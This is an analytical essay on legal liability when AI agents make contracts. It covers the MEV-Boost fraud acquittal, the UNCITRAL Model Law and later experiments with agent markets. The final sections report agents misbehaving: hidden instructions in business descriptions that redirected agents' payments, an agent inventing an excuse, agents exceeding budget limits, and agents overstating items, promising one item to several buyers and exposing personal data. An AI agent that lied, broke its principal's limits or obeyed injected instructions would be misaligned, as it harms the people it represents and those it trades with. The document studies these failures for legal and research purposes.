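The prosecutors' broadest argument was that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to behave as an honest one. The defence replied that at least two other participants stood between the bots and the validator, and that the brothers had no contract with the bots' operators and had never communicated with them.

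These arguments raise the question of whether a program can be deceived. A bot has no beliefs, so a court has to ask whether a false input changed what the program did, or whether it misled the people who ran it. The prosecutors relied on testimony from the bots' owners that they would not have allowed the trades had they known what would happen next. Almost any trader who loses money could truthfully say the same, so the testimony does little to distinguish fraud from a bad bet. Yakira's bots proposed more than 10,000 transactions a day, and he cannot have considered each one. He could expect in a general way that MEV-Boost would protect his orders, but that expectation came from the software's design, not from anything the brothers had told him.

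### Were the software's rules the only rules?

The defence compared the brothers' conduct to stealing a base in baseball, according to Unchained. The comparison is weak because a move that the rules of a game allow can still be part of a fraud on someone else. Blockworks' opinion piece *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, published after the trial, noted that deliberately throwing a pitch in the dirt is not a crime, yet federal prosecutors had charged two Cleveland pitchers over their pitches in a betting case.

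Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, made the more ambitious argument that open networks define honesty mathematically and carry out punishment through code, and that outside authorities destabilise these networks by adding expectations about fairness afterwards (DL News, *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared*).

Ethereum validators must put down a deposit and can lose part of it for breaking the protocol. The brothers paid such a penalty for their message to the relay. Judge Jessica Clarke asked Looby whether the penalty operated like a rule, and he said it was only a disincentive. A penalty can mean that someone broke a rule, as a parking fine does, or it can be a charge for something permitted, like a parking fee. Ethereum's software doesn't determine which kind its penalty is.

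Kudla had a better source for a rule in MEV-Boost's published specifications, which described its design as meant to prevent validators from modifying blocks. Flashbots, the organisation that created MEV-Boost, also fixed the bug within 24 hours. This is good evidence of what the designers wanted, but weaker evidence of what users had agreed to, since MEV-Boost had no terms of service.

The brothers' lawyers accepted in a footnote that conduct the code permits could still be illegal, for instance if it broke a regulation, and they expressly declined to rely on the slogan "code is law". They argued that no such rule outside the code existed here.

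The DeFi Education Fund (2025), which lobbies for decentralised finance, developed the point in a brief to the court. Its example was spoofing, the offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty after the flash crash. Traders on a regulated exchange agree to binding rules against spoofing, so an order there signals a real intention to buy or sell, and a spoofed order is false. Ethereum's users have agreed to no such rules. This argument is stronger than Coin Center's because it explains how the same order could be a lie in one market and not in another without placing either market beyond the law.

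### The trial and the hung jury

The brothers first asked Clarke to dismiss the case in December 2024, arguing among other things that they had no fair warning that their conduct was criminal. She refused in July 2025. Her ruling let prosecutors argue that the brothers had committed fraud by manipulating automated bots, a theory that Dearington and Vora called novel in *MIT Bros.' Crypto Charges Provide Fraud Test Case For Gov't* (2025). The ruling did not settle whether the theory was right. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, and Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reported that Clarke needed more facts to decide whether the brothers had fair warning. They were free to raise that argument again.

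The trial lasted three weeks. In her closing argument, Kudla conceded that there was no specific law on blockchain fraud, but told jurors that people may not lie for gain on Ethereum, just as they may not by telephone. The lawyers also disputed what the brothers had to know to be guilty. Clarke told the jury that acting wrongfully meant acting with a bad purpose, and that prosecutors did not have to prove the brothers knew their actions were illegal.

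Jurors deliberated for three days and sent Judge Clarke 11 notes. They repeatedly asked for definitions of terms such as "unlawful" and "misleading". In one of the last notes they described sleepless nights and said that half of them had broken down in tears. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

One juror told a reporter that the jury had agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law to them. This is one juror's account, but the jury's requests for definitions support it. A more detailed ledger would not have helped these jurors, because they needed to know what counted as a false statement between two programs. Within days of the mistrial, prosecutors said they wanted to try the brothers again in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Peraire-Bueno*.

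### The acquittal of November 2026

There will be no second trial because Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit it and conspiracy to launder money. A federal judge can do this if the evidence could not support a conviction even when read in the prosecution's favour, so Clarke did not have to decide which side's account she preferred.

According to Reuters's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, which The Jerusalem Post carried, Clarke found no misrepresentation in the brothers' trades and noted that they had not taken place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. The message to the relay contained false data, but the relay's software never checked it. Clarke held that the false data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and so could not be material. According to *Code is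 Law* (Toon, 2026), she accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not rule on whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed some other crime.

Clarke's reasoning about the relay bears on whether a program can be deceived. She asked whether the false data changed what the relay, a piece of software, did. By that test, a false message could be material if a program acted on it. The test also leaves the owner of a program that checks nothing with less to complain about than the owner of a careful one, which is awkward. The result may be different for agents built on language models. A relay examines a few fixed items, but a purchasing agent reads whatever the other side writes, and a false claim that only 200 valves remain in stock might well change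 its next offer.

The acquittal is probably final because the brothers' jury reached no verdict. Sidley's *Back Before the Fifth Circuit* explains that the government generally cannot appeal an acquittal if success would mean a second trial. It can appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has convicted, because a successful appeal would restore the guilty verdict.

A higher court may still consider similar arguments in the case of Avraham Eisenberg, to which Clarke compared this one. Eisenberg exploited a flaw in a cryptocurrency lending service in 2022. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 another judge in the same court overturned the verdict, and prosecutors appealed. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the judge found prosecutors had not proved a false statement and had not sufficiently linked the conduct to New York. The appeal judges could therefore decide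 the case on the link to New York alone, without ruling on whether Eisenberg made a false statement.

### What a contract claim would have to prove

In a criminal trial the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant has no duty to point out gaps in its case, as NACDL (2026), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, stressed in a Supreme Court brief. Someone who sues for breach of contract has to meet only the lower civil standard. They must prove that a contract existed, what it required and that the other side did not perform it, but they do not have to prove a lie or a bad purpose. The brothers' acquittal does not prevent the bots' operators from suing, though a contract claim would probably fail because the operators had no agreement with the brothers.

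Companies whose agents buy from each other are in a better position. Suppose the valve buyer's agent is about to order 1,000 valves at $40 each when an affiliate of the seller orders 5,000 on the same trading platform. Stock now looks scarce, so the buyer's agent raises its offer to $46. The seller accepts, and the affiliate cancels its order. The two agents' logs are identical.

To convict the seller's managers of fraud, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the affiliate's order was a false statement and that the managers meant to deceive. The buyer, who wants $6,000 back, has an easier task. Courts often let a party cancel a contract because of an important false statement, even one made honestly.

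The buyer would still need evidence from outside the logs, such as emails between the seller and its affiliate. A tamper-evident record can prove that the affiliate sent the order and then cancelled it, but not that the order was a sham. The seller could also use Looby's argument that placing an order makes no promise about what will happen next. That argument would be much harder to make if the platform's terms required every order to be genuine.

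## The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting and the question of who is bound

A company that sues for breach of contract has to show that its opponent is bound by what the opponent's agent did. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has ten short articles on this subject. A model law is a text that countries can enact with or without changes, and it has legal force only in countries that enact it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide to each article.

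The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention. This includes deterministic programs as well as AI agents, and the law still applies if an employee monitors the software. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed how it was formed. Neither company in the valve dispute could therefore argue that machines cannot make contracts, though each could still argue that the agents' replies did not match or that the terms were too vague.

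### Whose act the order was

Article 7 covers attribution, which means deciding whose act a system's output is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the output counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose.

Suppose the valve companies had signed a framework contract before their agents began to trade. The contract treats any order carrying the buyer's digital signature as the buyer's act, but the purchasing manager must also confirm orders above $50,000. An order for 1,000 valves at $40 each would then bind the buyer at once, while an order for 10,000 at $38 each would first need the manager's confirmation. The rules of a trading platform that both companies had joined could include the same clause.

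Companies that have never dealt with each other will often have no such agreement, so the fallback rule decides who used the system. According to the guide, the answer depends on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the type of contract and the customs of the trade. The valve example is easy, since each company deployed its own agent and set its limits. The answer is less obvious when a software firm runs the agent on its own servers and the buyer only types in a budget. The buyer still counts as the user in most such cases, because the user and the operator can be different people, and the user does not have to know what the system is doing at the time.

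Article 7 also prevents a party from denying attribution solely because the result was unexpected. The buyer therefore cannot disown the larger order just by proving that its agent was never supposed to place it.

The guide describes attribution as linking an output to a person instead of to the machine. This does not establish where a message came from or what the parties agreed. The guide separates attribution from authentication, which means verifying that a message came from a particular sender. If the seller presents an acceptance that the buyer's system never sent, a court has to find out where it came from before it can apply Article 7. If the two agents clearly agreed on 1,000 valves and the seller's agent then entered 10,000 in its order system, the seller is still bound by its agreement to 1,000. If the buyer's agent answered "Agreed, please proceed" to a message quoting both quantities,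 Article 7 attributes those words to the buyer, but a court has to use ordinary contract law to determine what they meant.

### When a party may refuse an unexpected order

The exception is in Article 8, which is in square brackets because a country can adopt the rest of the Model Law without it. During the drafting, some participants thought that national rules on mistake already covered the problem and that a special rule might interfere with them. Others thought a special rule would help countries whose law was less developed.

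The article starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. However, the other side cannot rely on a system's action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

If the buyer's agent really did accept 10,000 valves at $38 despite a $50,000 limit, whether the buyer could reasonably have expected this depends on the circumstances at the time, not on what its managers actually thought. The buyer has a fairly good case if it built the limit into its payment software and an unknown bug disabled it. Its case is weaker if it merely wrote "try to stay under $50,000" in the agent's instructions, since anyone who uses a language model should know that it may not follow every instruction. The rule is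 meant for outcomes so far from what was expected that the party would have refused the deal or made it only on fundamentally different terms. An order at more than nine times the intended cost would surely qualify.

The buyer must then meet the condition about the seller's knowledge. If the buyer had ordered about 1,000 valves every quarter for three years, a tenfold jump should have led the seller to question the order. If the buyer was a new customer, an order for 10,000 at a small volume discount would have looked normal, and the buyer stays bound. The price would not have alerted the seller, because $38 is only 5 per cent below $40.

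If the buyer succeeded under Article 8, the seller could not rely on the acceptance of 10,000 valves. The buyer would not get a contract for 1,000 instead, and if there was no other acceptance, there is no contract. The article does not cover who pays the freight.

The guide extends the exception to programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. In the version of the dispute where the buyer's agent accepts 10,000 and its later proposal to cut the order gets lost, the exception probably does not help the buyer, because the seller could not have known about a message it never received. If an outsider hides an instruction in a web page that leads the buyer's agent to order ten times too many valves, the order is still the buyer's act under Article 7, and the exception applies only if the seller should have noticed that something was wrong. If the seller planted the instruction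 itself, the condition about knowledge is met.

When the seller also uses an AI agent, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. The drafters considered a rule that would let a court infer a user's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it was used, but left this to judges. Agency law offers a possible answer, since it treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows. DeMott, who sees AI agents as tools, thinks that applying this rule to AI could simplify litigation. Mik is wary because the rule was made for human knowledge, and a company could end up "knowing" everything its model had processed. The "should have known" part of Article 8 avoids some of this difficulty. A seller ought to know its own sales history, so a judge can ask whether a reasonable seller with those records would have questioned the order, without deciding what the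 model knew.

Article 8 does not allocate the burden of proof. Under ordinary national rules, a buyer that relies on an exception would probably have to prove it, and much of the evidence about what the seller should have known is in the seller's files. The Model Law does not oblige anyone to keep logs or hand them over, and Article 9 only preserves disclosure duties in other laws. The guide gives operation logs as an example of useful information but notes that the parties may have no access to them if an outside supplier runs the system.

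### Which countries have adopted it

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law so far. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September lists none, but this is weak evidence because the table has no column for the Model Law, and a country might have copied the articles without appearing there. Earlier UNCITRAL texts also spread slowly. More than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024.

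A second model law may speed up adoption. The Commonwealth, an association of 56 mostly former British territories, has a 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade that covers automated contracting. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it is written as an ordinary statute and is meant to make it easier for member states to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. Nearly all Canadian provinces adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law in a similar way, through a uniform act drawn up in 1999.

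Countries also disagree about how much they need a new law. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier texts fall short when AI acts autonomously. The guide is more conservative and assumes that existing contract law can deal with automated contracts once a few obstacles are removed. American experience gives the guide's position some support.

### The American statute

The United States has had a rule for deals between two programs since 1999, when the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act appeared. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. Section 14 of the Act provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without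 a person's review, so the definition includes AI agents.

Under Section 9, which covers attribution, an electronic record binds a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats an electronic agent as the person's tool. The result is much the same as under Article 7, but the Act treats attribution more as a matter of proof. A party may show whose act the record was in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked.

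Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission. In the commentary's example, which resembles the valve dispute, a buyer orders 100 widgets and a computer system changes the order to 1,000. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the valve companies had agreed that each agent must repeat the quantity and total price before an order becomes final, but only the buyer's agent did so. If the seller's agent would have revealed the mismatch by repeating them, the buyer could avoid the order for 10,000. The Model Law has no equivalent rule, but it would benefit from one because the rule gives both companies a reason to check for errors.

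The section also lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must notify the other side promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it, and the parties cannot waive this right by agreement. The Future of Privacy Forum sees this as a reason for providers of shopping agents to add confirmation prompts and spending limits. The rule does not help the valve buyer, because no individual dealt with either agent. It may not help many consumers who use their own agents either, since it covers errors "made by the individual", and when a shopping agent misreads a clear instruction, the error is the agent's. The Act leaves such cases to the general law of mistake.

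### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Companies can also agree on rules by contract without waiting for a legislature. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association of lawyers and academics, is writing contract terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is still a working draft, with version 7 dated 28 May, and ELI's governing bodies have not approved it. In 2025, ELI adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants, which are broader than the Model Law because they also cover the contract between the consumer and the assistant's supplier.

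Like Article 7, the basic term makes the party who uses a system bear the legal effects of what the system does. The drafters also offer several ways to exclude an "unexpected outcome" and three definitions of that phrase. The choice of definition can decide the valve dispute, for example, if the buyer set its $50,000 limit privately in its own agent's settings and the agent accepted 10,000 valves at $38 each anyway.

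| An outcome is unexpected if it | The order for 10,000 valves |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Not unexpected if the contract has no spending limit |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the system and its purposes | Depends on facts such as the buyer's earlier orders |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Unexpected if the contract let the buyer set its own limit |

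The last definition strongly favors the buyer, since the seller could not see the limit. None of the three includes the requirement in Article 8 that the other side knew or should have known. A seller that accepts the last definition could do everything right and still have to take back 10,000 valves, so it would be wise to insist that the limit appear in the contract or in the agents' messages.

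The draft also has four versions of the rule for unexpected outcomes. In the simplest, the buyer is not bound by an unexpected outcome. Another lets the buyer object promptly and ask the seller to review the order with it, but the buyer gets out only if the seller agrees, so a seller that wants its $380,000 can refuse. The other two versions require the buyer to give prompt notice that it rejects the order. Under one of them, the buyer remains bound if the notice is late. The other does not specify the effect of late notice, but it lets the buyer keep an unexpected deal if it wants to, so the buyer can wait to see how the market moves. If the price of valves rises to $45 before it has to decide, it can keep 10,000 valves at $38 and gain $70,000, and if the price falls, it can reject the order. The requirement that notice be prompt limits this, but the draft does not define "prompt" or specify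 when the time starts to run.

The comments on the draft acknowledge that "unexpected outcome" has no settled definition. It could include every malfunction, defect, error and outside interference, or, on the narrowest view, only results that come from the system's ability to learn and that no fault explains. Companies that leave the phrase undefined may therefore not have agreed on which of these outcomes it covers.

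Two other terms are meant to prevent errors. Each party promises that its agent's settings match any parameters in the contract and that it uses a system the contract permits. Under one option, a party that uses a different system may have to compensate the other side and lose the right to argue that an outcome was unexpected.

The draft has no term that requires the parties to keep or exchange logs, or that determines whose log prevails if they differ. This is a serious gap, because a party that wants to escape an order has to prove what happened and, under the most generous definition, what its own settings were at the time. Often only that party has the evidence. A buyer that regretted a genuine order could lower its agent's limit afterwards, change the date in the log and claim that the agent had exceeded the limit. Companies that adopt the terms should add a duty to preserve settings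 and messages in a form that neither party can alter alone.

For consumers, the European Commission proposed binding rules on 11 November 2026 as part of its Digital Fairness Act. The rules would not apply to contracts between two companies. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company offering a purchasing agent would have to let the consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for instance those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract, the consumer would have to confirm that contract whatever they had chosen. The proposal would also relax some duties to provide information where both sides are automated. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council have still to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

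### Should the user always be bound?

These texts take different positions in a wider debate about how strict attribution should be. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge their conduct by objective standards. For contracts, this means an agent's user is bound by what a reasonable person on the other side would take the agent's words to mean.

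There are good reasons for this approach. It treats agents the way courts already treat human negotiators. The user can also test the agent, restrict what it may do and decide not to use it, whereas the counterparty sees only messages. If a company could escape a contract by showing that its agent had malfunctioned, every seller would have to worry about how every buyer's software works. A buyer that regretted a deal could nearly always rerun the negotiation until the agent did something else, then call the original result a malfunction.

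Opponents of strict attribution think that malfunction, hijacking or lack of authority should sometimes excuse the user. In their best argument, they compare an AI agent to a purchasing clerk who exceeds a $50,000 limit. If the clerk lacks apparent authority, the order does not bind the employer, but under strict attribution the employer would be bound if software had placed the same order. It is hard to see why the seller should be better off because it dealt with a machine.

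One answer is that a clerk is a separate person who can disobey, whereas a tool is part of how the company acts. The tool theory rests on this distinction, which restates the difference more than it justifies it. A more practical answer is that a seller can learn something about a clerk's authority from the clerk's job title and past dealings, or by telephoning the office, while an AI agent's limits are often invisible. That argument gets weaker if agents start to send proof of their limits with their offers. A seller that had received a valid statement of a $50,000 limit would have little reason to complain if a court held the seller to that limit.

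People disagree more about hijacking. The law generally does not hold someone to a signature that a stranger forged, and an order that a stranger triggered with hidden instructions looks similar. But the order comes from the buyer's own system, and the buyer decided which web pages and messages its agent could read. If the buyer was careless and the seller was innocent, it seems fairer for the buyer to bear the loss. If the buyer took every reasonable precaution, both companies are innocent, and there is no very satisfying answer.

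Much depends on who could have prevented the error more easily. Before the negotiation, this is almost always the agent's user. Once an odd order has arrived, it may be the seller, who can easily send a message asking whether the buyer really wants ten times the usual quantity. Article 8 fits this quite well because it leaves the risk with the user unless the other side had a reason to ask. Its weakness is that companies will argue about what counts as a reason, and strict attribution would avoid those arguments.

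### Who bears the loss in the end

A buyer bound to pay the seller may still be able to recover the money from whoever made or supplied its agent. Article 7 expressly separates attribution from liability, and the guide confirms that the Model Law leaves claims against a supplier to other law.

Suppose a court holds the buyer to the order for 10,000 valves. The buyer pays $380,000 instead of $40,000, then resells the 9,000 valves it does not need at $30 each, for $270,000, leaving a loss of $70,000. If the supplier promised that the agent would never exceed the spending limit, the buyer has a straightforward claim for breach of that promise. But software contracts often disclaim such promises and cap the supplier's liability, for instance at a year's fees. With fees of $12,000, the buyer would recover at most that amount and bear the other $58,000.

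The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user, because the doctrine of unconscionability lets courts strike out grossly unfair terms. The doctrine mostly helps consumers, since judges expect a company that buys purchasing software to read the contract and either negotiate the terms it does not like or insure against them.

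A negligence claim avoids some of the problems with the contract but has its own. Courts in many American states do not allow such claims against the maker of a defective product for purely financial loss, and leave the buyer to whatever its contract provides. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law does not create a new claim, and the buyer would still have to prove that the supplier breached a duty and thereby caused the loss. The supplier could still argue that the buyer was at fault for setting no hard limit, and could probably rely on the cap in its contract.

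The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, with exclusions for professional use. A purely financial loss does not trigger liability. The valve buyer could not claim, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. A consumer whose agent bought ten refrigerators instead of one would also have lost only money, and would have to rely on contract law, national rules on negligence or the protection that comes with a payment card.

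Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, has proposed a new type of corporate entity for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). The Model Law, by contrast, treats automated systems as tools without legal personality. If one of these Delaware entities bought the valves, the seller might be able to recover only what the entity owned. Sellers would then want to know how much money an entity had before accepting its orders.

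### Amazon v. Perplexity and the missing precedent

Commentators have linked one recent American ruling to the tool theory. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. A district judge provisionally barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the order never took effect. It was vacated on 4 August by the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) summarises the decision for retailers.

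The appeal concerned unauthorised access to computers under a 1986 federal statute and its Californian counterpart. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. This conclusion rested partly on how Comet works, since the agent's instructions passed through the user's own device and Perplexity's servers did not connect directly to Amazon's. An agent that runs entirely on its supplier's servers might lead to a different result. The ruling was also preliminary. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on these claims, sent the case back and left Amazon free to sue for breach of its terms of service.

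The reasoning is consistent with Article 7, because both attribute the act to the person who directs the software. But the judges did not have to decide whether a customer must pay for something the agent bought by mistake, and a rule about who accesses a computer system does not necessarily determine who is party to a contract. The valve seller could cite the case as little more than an analogy.

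No court appears to have decided a contract dispute between two agents built on language models. In the closest decisions, the programs in *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about cancelled cryptocurrency trades, were deterministic, and one side in *Moffatt v Air Canada* was a person. The first court to hear a case like the valve dispute will have to combine these precedents with ordinary contract law. If it sits in one of the 49 American states with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, it will also have to apply the Act's sections on electronic agents, which legislators wrote when those agents were programs that followed fixed rules.

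## Project Deal and other experiments with agents on both sides

No court has ruled on such a dispute, so the best evidence of how deals between agents go wrong comes from experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold people's real belongings for a week in December 2025. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no person approved any of them. Other researchers have run larger markets with simulated goods and counted the errors. Separate studies test whether an AI model can read the log of a failed task and identify the agent that caused the failure.

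### A week of trading

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings on Slack, haggled in ordinary language, and closed deals without consulting anyone. Afterward, the employees met and handed over the goods.

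The company ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the employees did not learn which until they had answered a survey. Since the same item could sell in several markets, the company could compare the prices different models got for it.

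In one market, an Opus agent offered a broken folding bicycle for $75. The buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65. In another market, a Haiku agent representing the same owner sold the bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

The average gap was smaller. Among 161 items that sold in at least two markets, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so either difference is more than a fifth of a typical sale. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

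The employees did not seem to notice the gap. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices, because 28 people are too few to detect a modest preference and an average near 4 could result from a mix of deals unfair to the buyer and deals unfair to the seller. Still, people who cannot see what a better agent would have obtained have little reason to complain, so many losses of this kind may never become disputes.

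### What an odd deal proves

One model bargained less well, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either agent misread a message or broke an instruction. The bicycle's owner might still suspect an error after receiving $38 and later hearing about the $65. A price band would mislead a judge here, because $38 is 42 per cent below $65, far enough for US exchanges to cancel a share trade even under their widest threshold. A broken bicycle also has no market price to measure from. Article 8 of the UN Model Law would not help the owner either, because a buyer who gets a broken bicycle for $38 has no particular reason to think that the seller's agent has malfunctioned.

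A purchase can look strange and still be authorised. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself after its owner told it to buy itself a gift for under $5. Someone who saw only the sale would probably call it a malfunction. Another employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. He presumably did not want two, but the seller's agent had no way to detect this, so in a real dispute he would probably have to keep it.

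The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), suggests that such purchases will be common. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and, after a five-minute chat with Claude about their tastes, sent an agent to trade for another. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A buyer cannot fairly ask the seller to pay for a mistake the buyer's agent made because it knew too little about the buyer.

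False statements are a better ground for complaint. While two agents were arranging a free day out with an employee's dog, one falsely said that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. This made no difference to the arrangement, but if an agent had invented a repair history for the bicycle, the buyer might have been able to cancel the sale.

A judge would need the whole conversation to decide such a claim. In the published exchange about the bicycle, the buyer's agent writes that the seller's agent mentioned problems with the tyres and the latch, but the seller's agent writes only that the bicycle needs a little work. Anthropic may have shortened the exchange, or the buyer's agent may have invented the details. If the latch later failed and the buyer complained, it would matter a good deal which was true.

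The company did not test any way of settling disputes, and the experiment's design made disputes unlikely. The volunteers worked for the maker of the agents and traded cheap things with colleagues, using money the company had given them, so they had little reason to cheat. Both agents in every deal were Claude models and wrote in the same Slack channel, so both sides had the same record. In three of the markets, no goods changed hands. The price comparison is also imperfect because it covers only completed deals, and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at bargaining.

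### How often agents break their limits

In the valve dispute, the buyer's agent may have accepted an order far above its spending limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Nine models bargained with one another over vehicles, electronics and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and both had instructions to reject any deal that broke their limit.

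Results varied widely by model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent as a seller. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the lowest over-budget rate, at 0.4 per cent, and OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest below-cost rate, at 0.3 per cent. Some budgets were deliberately set below the wholesale cost, so no acceptable deal existed and the agents should have walked away. Some buyers' agents also paid more than the list price after revealing a budget that allowed it.

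The researchers used GPT-4o to read each exchange, judge whether the buyer had accepted, and extract the price. If GPT-4o misread a vague reply, its mistake would appear in the results as the bargaining agents' mistake. Companies that use a model to turn a conversation into an order could have the same problem.

Newer models break their limits less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in none. In the part of *TERMS-Bench* (2026) that used real product descriptions, none of eleven models agreed to a deal when no price could have suited both sides.

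A loss-making contract is therefore better evidence of a fault when the agent ran on a strong model. But these agents had the information they needed to calculate their profit, whereas a company that gives its agent an out-of-date cost can lose money on every deal even if the agent works perfectly. The other side usually cannot see those costs, so a loss rarely shows that the other side should have noticed a mistake.

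Liang and Xu also qualify the finding that a stronger model gets better terms. This was true when both models came from the same developer, as in Project Deal. When they came from different developers, who made the model mattered more than how strong it was. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the gains from trade when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. A business that does badly in a negotiation may therefore just have chosen a model from the wrong developer.

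### Hasty choices and hidden instructions

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which the agents of up to 100 customers dealt with the agents of 300 restaurants or building contractors. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. In trials with three offers, the models chose the first between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and a business that answered first was typically 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen as one that answered late. If a buyer complains that its agent never compared prices, the agent was therefore behaving as these models normally do.

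Some businesses in the experiment put hidden instructions in their descriptions, such as an order to always choose that business. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, this often redirected all payments to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The record of such a purchase would show an ordinary offer, acceptance and payment. The evidence of cheating would be in the description the agent read beforehand, so a provenance record that covers only the messages between the two agents would omit it.

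The marketplace did prevent disputes over which offer an agent had accepted. Businesses made offers on order forms that listed items, quantities and prices, and each payment named the form it accepted. An agent there could not have answered "Agreed, please proceed" to two quotes at once, as the valve buyer's agent may have done. But the software did not support refunds, so a customer who got the wrong meal could do nothing about it.

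### Sales that both sides recorded as complete

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the situations that lead to lawsuits. It simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded for 30 days, with a record of who owned each item and its true condition. The researchers then changed the model behind 20 of the agents and continued for another week. They did this with five models in three separate markets.

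Under their ordinary instructions, the agents had to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. Across the 15 runs with these instructions, the tested agents agreed to 1,457 deals. The table shows their total failures. "Carried through" means a failure had its full effect, for instance because the sale was completed.

| Failure | Attempts | Carried through |
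|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 2 |
| Listing an item the seller did not have | 34 | 7 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 58 |
| Confirming a deal before inspection or delivery | 188 | 88 |
| Exposing personal details or moving a deal off the platform | 1,011 | 269 |
| Claiming an unsupported reputation | 26 | 0 |

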